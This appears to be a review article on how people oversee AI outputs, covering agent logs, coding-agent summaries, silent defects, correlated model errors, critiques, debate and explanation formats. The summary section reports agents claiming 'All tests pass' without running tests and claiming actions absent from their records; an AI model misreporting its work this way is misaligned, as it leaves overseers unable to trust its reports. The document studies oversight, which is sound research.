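In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six participants. Three noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. Participants described the log as wordy and repetitive. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

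Participants missed these errors while they had a detailed log, but the log's length may not have been the cause. They were handling several tasks at once, and nobody did the same tasks with a shorter log.

The second study compared three ways of condensing a finished log. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written justification linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and assumptions the agent had made. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. The participants judged three answers with each design, two wrong and one right, and could always open the full log.

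| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 30 s |
| Written justification | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages that inference because its steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out incorrectly. Participants did better with the specification, but they took longest with it and opened the full log more often than with the other designs. Each design had different questions, though, so the errors may have been easier to catch with the specification. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some questions.

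For the third study, the researchers built on the specification and recruited 12 new people. The redesigned display kept the whole log and added highlights, links and a list of requirements, each marked as met, unmet or unknown. Each person judged four answers with the standard log and four with the redesign. Each set of four included two wrong answers, and the researchers balanced which answers appeared with which display. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

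| | Standard log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally counted as small, medium and large. People who found an error did so faster with the redesign (g = −0.65), but overall accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from cases where the answer being checked was right, and the error detection rate was 54% with both displays.

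The redesign raised confidence most when people missed an error (g = 0.85). People using the standard log were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the redesign. Re-checking only the approvals that overseers felt unsure about would have caught some mistakes with the standard log, but might have caught almost none with the redesign.

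These results come from 12 people. The 95% interval for the change in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the redesign may not have saved any time, and the interval for the change in confidence barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

Still, the design may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. The tick looked like the result of a check, although it only repeated the agent's claim. Participants often tested the parts where an error would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

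### How much of the work reaches the summary?

When a full log is too long to read, a shorter account might help, and Friedman and colleagues' results hinted that a medium length might suit readers best. Most coding agents already end with a summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the automatic record of what the agents did in 5,851 sessions with real developers.

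The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions. That isn't a flaw in itself, because a summary is meant to leave things out, and a developer doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened.

The researchers also had a language model reconstruct the list of actions from each summary and scored the result from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.20, which they interpret as a reader recovering about a fifth of what happened. But the score mostly reflects length. A perfectly accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, close to the median score of 0.14. No human readers took part, so the result doesn't show how well a developer would understand the session.

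The individual claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, and a third claimed to have created a request for other developers to review its changes, but neither agent's record contained the step it described.

A person checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the record for 36. The sample included only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so this result does not give an error rate for summaries in general. An unsupported claim may also be true. For example, if a summary says the tests passed but nobody ran them, they might well have passed if run. A language model found support for 66 of the same claims, so a developer who asks another model to check a summary might get an overly generous verdict.

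Summaries also tended to drift towards the agent's original plan. Agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average. When an agent had kept to its plan, the order of events in its summary usually matched the record at least as well as it matched the plan. The further the agent had strayed, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the record. The comparison is crude because each summary had only about four claims, but the trend was strong and remained after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, record and summary.

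An overseer can't reliably confirm that an agent did what it promised by checking that its summary agrees with its plan. The record of the agent's actions is a better check because the agent did not write it.

A summary that leaves out many of the agent's actions isn't a useful warning sign of problems with its code. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the code, summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

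### When the checks pass but the code is wrong

Even a true report that the tests passed can mislead, because the tests may not cover the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who knew some Python. Each person used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had faults that the checks missed, which the researchers called silent defects. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

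Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they could not move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers traced how far participants got in each case.

| What happened with the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones that missed it | 23 |
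| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had done some extra checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent in general terms to check its work would not reveal it.

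People can miss a defect even when the clue is visible, as five people did when they produced the right evidence and misread it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Longer checking may have helped, but part of the difference is the time it took to fix the defect after finding it. Skill seems to have mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task.

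Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. They made extra checks in about 91% of cases in both halves, but in the second half more of those checks tested a specific requirement and exposed the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or suspicion. One participant who had failed a task thought the questions might contain a trap, a reason for vigilance that wouldn't apply at work.

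A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so a larger experiment is needed to test this difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could point out which requirements no test covers. For the billing task, one extra sentence, "No test includes a refund", might be enough to direct the programmer to the fault. They did not test the idea, so it is unclear how many more defects people would catch or how often such a sentence would make them doubt correct code.

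## Does a second explanation or an opposing argument help?

A sentence such as "No test includes a refund" helps because it shows the programmer something the agent's own checks missed. An AI system can also add something more general, such as another answer to the same question, a critique of the first answer, or an argument for the opposite answer. Each takes time to read, and that time is wasted if the addition repeats the first answer's mistake. Forty years ago, software engineers measured how often separate pieces of work fail together.

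### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote settles any disagreement. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But eight programs failed together on two inputs, and at least two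 failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent.

The researchers had told the students not to discuss the work, and programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. The students had made similar mistakes separately. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing tends to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

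Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It obtained 48 working programs using five coding tools, a range of models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected.

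Most of the shared failures came from how the programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them. The same mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Majority voting still helped, because it removed errors that only one program in a group made. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of any group could outvote. About 32% of the groups still failed on some inputs, because voting couldn't remove errors that two of the three programs shared. Those groups failed on about 416 inputs on average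 and never on more than 419, so most were probably failing on the same inputs.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. This happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time among 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

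In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They would be expected to agree more than if they chose at random, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the rest, but their agreement can still mislead an overseer who takes it as confirmation. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

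Researchers also measure the correlation between models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to competition mathematics, converts N answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent answers = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by one model are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. In the paper's test, giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not solve this problem.

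The table applies the formula to two answers. The first two rows use correlations from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which models made rough numerical estimates. The other rows use correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which models judged which of two replies was better. The tasks differ too much to compare figures between the two papers.

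| Where the two answers come from | Error correlation | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same small model, asked twice | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Two different small models | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Two of Google's Gemini models | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| A leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download | 0.07 | 1.87 |

Asking the same small model twice adds almost nothing. Repetition averages out the random variation between its attempts, but the error it tends to make on a particular question remains. The errors of two leading models from different companies were no more independent than those of two Gemini models. Open-weight models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but they were less accurate on this test, and adding them did not always give the best majority vote.

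Two more 2026 papers found similar overlap on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. *Hidden Clones* calculated that 17 models answering questions about images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

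Average correlations can also understate how often models are all wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than the correlations between pairs would suggest. The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from only 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another.

To get a second answer with different errors, an overseer should give the second model the original material and withhold the first answer, because the second model may just agree with it. Suppose a chatbot misreads the 14:40 on a traveller's ticket as 14:30. If she photographs the ticket for a second chatbot, it may read the time correctly, but if she types in "14:30", any model will repeat the error. A different type of model may help, and a source that isn't a language model, such as the timetable, should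 help more.

### What people make of several answers

Disagreement between two answers is useful because at least one of them must be wrong. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) showed people one or more passages generated by a language model, some of which contradicted each other. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the AI system was less capable but understood the information better. According to the abstract, this benefit was greatest when people read two passages.

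Lower trust and better understanding together would help an overseer. But someone who understands a set of passages better may still accept a wrong answer, and an earlier experiment on showing several answers at once found that people don't always treat disagreement as a warning. The benefit also depends on the models disagreeing when they are wrong. If two models shared errors as often as those in the Colombian law test, an overseer would see a conflict in only about one in eight of the cases where both were wrong.

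Agreement may be more dangerous. Someone who sees three chatbots give the same answer may treat it as three pieces of evidence, when under the formula it would count as little more than one. Participants in Yousif, Aboody and Keil's study made this mistake with reports that shared a source.

### Critiques and false criticisms

A critique points to a particular fault, so the reader can check one claim without comparing two complete answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic model to review code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic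 caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Whether a critic's false criticisms outweigh its benefit depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a critic finds the fault in 60% of wrong answers but also invents one in 30% of right answers. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it makes 300 real criticisms and 150 false ones. If only 100 are wrong, it makes 60 real criticisms and 270 false ones, so more than four in five are false. A critic that looks helpful in an experiment where half the answers are wrong could therefore be a nuisance in everyday use if errors are rarer there.

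Whether an opposing argument helps also depends on how easily the overseer can check its criticisms. She can test "This code ignores refunds" in a minute, so she loses little time if it is false. But she has no quick way to check "This summary gives too little weight to the second witness", and it may leave her doubting a sound summary.

A critic with the same information as the model that wrote an answer may make the same errors. It is more likely to find something new if it can run the code, open the cited document or draw on knowledge that the first model lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether critics help a weaker language model, acting as judge, check answers in subjects where the right answer is known. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026)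 reports that these judges benefited only when the models arguing before them were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Reasons for and against an answer

An explanation can also argue both for and against the same answer. The figures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) do not support its conclusion that, of four kinds of explanation, only this two-sided kind helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

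The participants were high school graduates recruited online, who would know enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half the answers were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

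The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace written by GPT-4o-mini. A fourth saw reasons why the answer was correct, and a fifth saw reasons why it might be correct and why it might not, both written by DeepSeek V3. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Sensitivity (d') and the leaning towards acceptance (c) are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

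| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

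People who saw reasoning traces accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, although the paper describes traces as "persuasive but not informative". Their d' was 0.57, slightly higher than the 0.54 for two-sided explanations, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The groups differed in bias. Traces made people more likely to accept answers overall, while two-sided explanations left that tendency the same as with the bare answer.

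False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, although Palod and colleagues also report that traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the answer-only result in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited people with limited knowledge for every group, so this can't explain why one group did worse. Two-sided explanations and summaries both led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone, though the paper describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that did.

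All of these differences could be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 percentage points. A simple calculation puts the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, at about 7.2 points, and it would probably be larger after accounting for each person making several judgements. The gains in d' from traces and two-sided explanations are each only about one and a half standard errors.

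Even if the figures are accurate, which explanation is better depends on how often the system is wrong. If it were right 90% of the time and people kept the same acceptance rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations, though they would still accept fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations.

The paper recommends two-sided explanations especially for people who can't solve the problem, but participants who said they couldn't were slightly more accurate with traces. Those shown traces correctly judged 58.9% of answers, compared with 56.7% for those shown two-sided explanations, and their false trust was slightly lower. Among participants who said they knew the answer at once, accuracy was highest with the bare answer, at 80%, compared with 61.5% with two-sided explanations. These subgroups are small, but the pattern resembles the one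 in teaching experiments, where explanations that help beginners can hinder experts.

People's ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether it helped them judge answers correctly. They found one-sided explanations helpful in 83% of cases and traces in 56.5%. But they judged correctly 56% of the time when they found a trace helpful, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. A hard-to-follow trace may be a sign that the model struggled with the problem.

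The published example suggests why the opposing argument added little. The model's answer to a calculus problem was correct. The reasons given against it were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or get a sign wrong and so reach a different option, not that the model had made either mistake. A model can write such warnings about any answer, so they help only if they become more specific or more convincing when the answer is wrong. DeepSeek V3 had to produce both sides every time, and it may have shared R1's errors because the same company made both models.

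An earlier experiment had a similarly modest result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. Showing people reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false reduced their overreliance on wrong explanations, but they did not do significantly better than those who used a search engine.

### Debates in front of a human judge

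In a debate, each side defends a different answer and can reply to the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so a judge could reach the right answer without being an expert. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right.

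The first human experiments found no benefit from opposing arguments. Parrish and colleagues tested them in two 2022 papers, using difficult questions about long passages. In the first, people who knew the passage wrote a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Readers who had not seen the whole passage were no more accurate with these arguments, but they were more accurate with short extracts that a person had chosen from the passage. The second paper added a round of rebuttals, and accuracy still did not improve.

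Later experiments let debaters quote from the passage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges who could not read the passage were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

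Judges may also resist correction because of what they already believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had both people with mainstream scientific views and sceptics judge claims about COVID-19. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of cases after a debate and 22.9% after a consultancy, or about 13% and 36% of the judgements they had initially got right. Consultancy was also more likely to make them more confident in a wrong judgement.

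Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these experiments, with 507 people. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One, about supersonic aircraft, was over whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. People chose between the two competing statements before and after reading the arguments.

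Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. However, the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. It is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's 48.8%, since the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. The result is encouraging, but weaker evidence for debate than the 16-point rise suggests.

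People who felt more confident after reading a debate were more often correct. Across this group and another that went on to discuss the debate with others, 61% of judgements made just after reading it were correct. The figure was 75% for the 28% of judgements in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore pass her less confident decisions to someone else.

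### Why the debate results differ

Whether the judge can read the source text explains much of the variation in results. When debaters can quote a passage that the judge can't see, the debate gives her new evidence. The short extracts in Parrish and colleagues' experiment also provided new evidence, and they helped when arguments did not. The advantage of debate shrinks when there is no hidden text. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which language models that judged debates of this kind did not consistently do better than when they answered the questions directly. An overseer who has the documents may therefore gain more from a link to the right page than from a debate about it.

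The difference in knowledge between the debaters and the judge also matters. When Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with language models as judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The fall was not statistically significant. Judges that already know most of the answers have little room to improve and can still switch from right answers to wrong ones. The human judges started with much less knowledge of these topics, so they had more to gain. Those who were less confident beforehand improved slightly more, but that difference could also be due to chance.

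False criticisms are unavoidable in these debates because one side always has to argue against the truth. The debate helps the judge only if she finds false criticisms less convincing than true ones. Quotations help her because she can check whether they support the claim. In calculus or medicine, she may be unable to tell a real criticism from an invented one, and the opposing argument may then only make her less certain of both sides' claims.

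Opposing goals can help even when both debaters are copies of the same model, as in Carro and colleagues' study, because each copy's goal leads it to point out weaknesses that the other would leave out. But this works only for weaknesses the model can recognise, and two copies will usually miss the same ones. Using different models, or giving the two sides different documents, would make it more likely that one side has information the other lacks.

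In all of these debates, one of the two answers was right, but an overseer can't count on that. For example, two copies of a chatbot could debate whether the traveller's train arrives at 17:05 or 17:15 when both answers are wrong because they are in London time and she wants the time in another zone.

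## Does showing the same reasoning in another form help?

A debate gives an overseer more claims to check. A designer could instead present the same reasoning in a form that is easier to check, such as a diagram, a program or a proof that a computer can verify. Some of these forms only rearrange what the model wrote, while others add a result that the model did not produce.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

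Most early experiments found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this was because the explanations saved people too little effort. People can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the AI system's answer, or accept the answer unchecked. In experiments on reading comprehension, for example, reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so people had little reason to use it.

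In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, they accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation. They also accepted fewer when the explanations were easier to follow and when they earned more for a right answer.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They listed 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether people and the AI system together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three people had also done better without the explanation. The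 pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known.

They compared useful explanations to solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. Finding a way out of a maze may mean trying every passage, but checking a drawn route only requires tracing it. A route that works proves that the exit is reachable, but one that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because another route may work. Many of the tasks in their list, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, have no equivalent of a route to check.

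Later evidence broadly fits this account. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes this as evidence that making an answer easier to verify is different from making it look more authoritative. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that the field has lacked a formal measure of whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and proposes measuring "error verifiability".

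### How much checking time is an extra form worth?

Another form of the same reasoning is worth adding if

chance of error × loss from a missed error × gain in detection > added checking cost

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of train times wrong, and each error a traveller misses delays her by an hour. If a drawing of the journey raises the share of errors she catches from 40% to 60%, it saves her an average of 0.10 × 0.20 × 60 = 1.2 minutes per answer. The drawing is then worth having if it adds less than 72 seconds to each check.

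This leaves out false alarms. If the drawing also makes her reject more of the right answers, the left side of the rule shrinks by

chance of a right answer × cost of a false alarm × rise in the false alarm rate

The table is based on the assumptions that the false alarm rate rises by 10 percentage points and that she spends a minute with the timetable on each false alarm.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Saved by catching more errors | Lost to extra false alarms | Checking time the drawing may add |
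|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 s | 5.4 s | 67 s |
| 50 | 36 s | 5.7 s | 30 s |
| 10 | 7.2 s | 5.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 5 | 3.6 s | 6.0 s | None |

When only five answers in 1,000 are wrong, the drawing does more harm than good, even if she can understand it instantly. It could still be valuable if an uncaught error would make her miss a flight rather than lose an hour.

Showing the reasoning in a new form can also make checking faster, so it may be worthwhile even if people catch slightly fewer errors.

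### Highlighted facts made people faster but less alert

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a form that saved time in this way. Language models repeated each question with its key facts marked, then marked the places in the answer that used those facts. The display showed matching marks in the same colour, so a reader could trace each figure back to the question.

In their experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to maths word problems and questions about short passages. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers with the coloured marks, and the other saw them with the marks removed. Everyone had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up. The d' and c values below are calculated from the published rates.

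| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Leaning towards acceptance (c) | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Highlighting cut checking time by about a quarter but made people much more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. Part of the increase in acceptance may come from the scoring. The researchers counted running out of time as a rejection, which was scored as a success when the answer was wrong. People without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their detection and false alarm rates.

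The wrong answers that people accepted suggest another reason. One question asked how many field goals a kicker scored in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two and answered "2", but the passage mentioned a third that the model did not highlight. Highlights direct the reader to the facts the model used, so they can draw attention away from a fact it missed.

Another question was about a festival that cost 420. Arash had 90 and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost, which is 84, so he still needed 246. The model calculated the 84 but didn't subtract it, and answered 330. It had highlighted the right facts, so a reader who checked only that each coloured figure matched the question would have found nothing wrong.

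Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would raise people's overall accuracy by about three percentage points across 17 sets of questions. The rates in the table imply that highlights raise accuracy as long as fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. But accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Under the payoff rule, the traveller loses an hour to a missed error and a minute to a false alarm. If 10% of answers are wrong, highlights save an average of 15 seconds of checking and 3 seconds of false alarms per answer, but add 63 seconds lost to missed errors. They would be worth using only if fewer than about 3% of answers were wrong.

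### The same solution as steps, a program or a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the display much more. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four whose average times suggested guessing or distraction. Each of the remaining 125 judged ten solutions to school maths problems, all in one randomly assigned format.

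One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The standard text presented the solution in paragraphs. The interactive version showed the prose one step at a time. In the program version, each step was a line of simplified code, and a panel showed the current values. In the graph, each quantity was a box, and arrows showed how one led to the next.

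Each participant judged ten solutions. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion, and the tenth was correct. Participants had no time limit. If they judged a solution wrong, they had to say which step contained the error.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
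| Standard text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat standard text on both kinds of accuracy by statistically significant margins, but the differences in time were not significant. The paper reports the same test result for accuracy, locating the error and time, which is probably a copying mistake, but it also reports separate comparisons between the formats.

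Zhou and colleagues call the first column of percentages an error detection rate, although it also counts judgments of the right solution. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A display that only made people more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement.

We can still work out limits on the true detection rates. If everyone who used the graph accepted the right solution, their detection rate was 84%, and if nobody did, it was 95%. The same calculation for standard text gives 71% to 82%, so people caught more errors with the graph regardless of how often they accepted the right solution. They also identified the faulty step more often, and being more suspicious in general would not have helped them tell which of four to seven steps was wrong.

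The effect on false alarms is much less clear. The paper plots accuracy on right solutions but gives no figures in the text. With about 31 people per format and one right solution each, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. Without the false alarm rate, we can't calculate d' or say whether the graph would be worth using where most solutions are right.

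Zhou and colleagues defend the mixture by saying that nine wrong and nine right solutions would have made the session too long and tiring. They could have given each person five wrong and five right solutions and varied which kinds of error each person saw.

### Was it the graph, the buttons or the layout?

Unlike standard text, all three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the known quantities, gave each quantity its own colour and let people control the display with buttons. Any of these features might have helped even if the reasoning had stayed in the same form.

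The interactive steps kept the prose, so they are the best evidence of how much the graph itself helped. People scored 7 percentage points higher with the interactive steps than with standard text, and 12 points higher with the graph. More than half of the graph's advantage could have come from features that all three interactive formats shared. The remaining 5 points might be due to the graph or to chance, since the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another.

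Showing one step at a time does not seem to have been essential either. People did about as well with the program form, which did not do this, as with the interactive steps. The layout remains a plausible cause. A participant who had the bathroom problem beside the solution did not need to scroll back or remember the figure to compare "six-inch tiles" with the step that converted their size to feet.

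To separate these causes, researchers would need to test a graph and well-laid-out prose, each with and without buttons. Until then, this study offers stronger support for putting the problem next to the solution than for drawing a graph.

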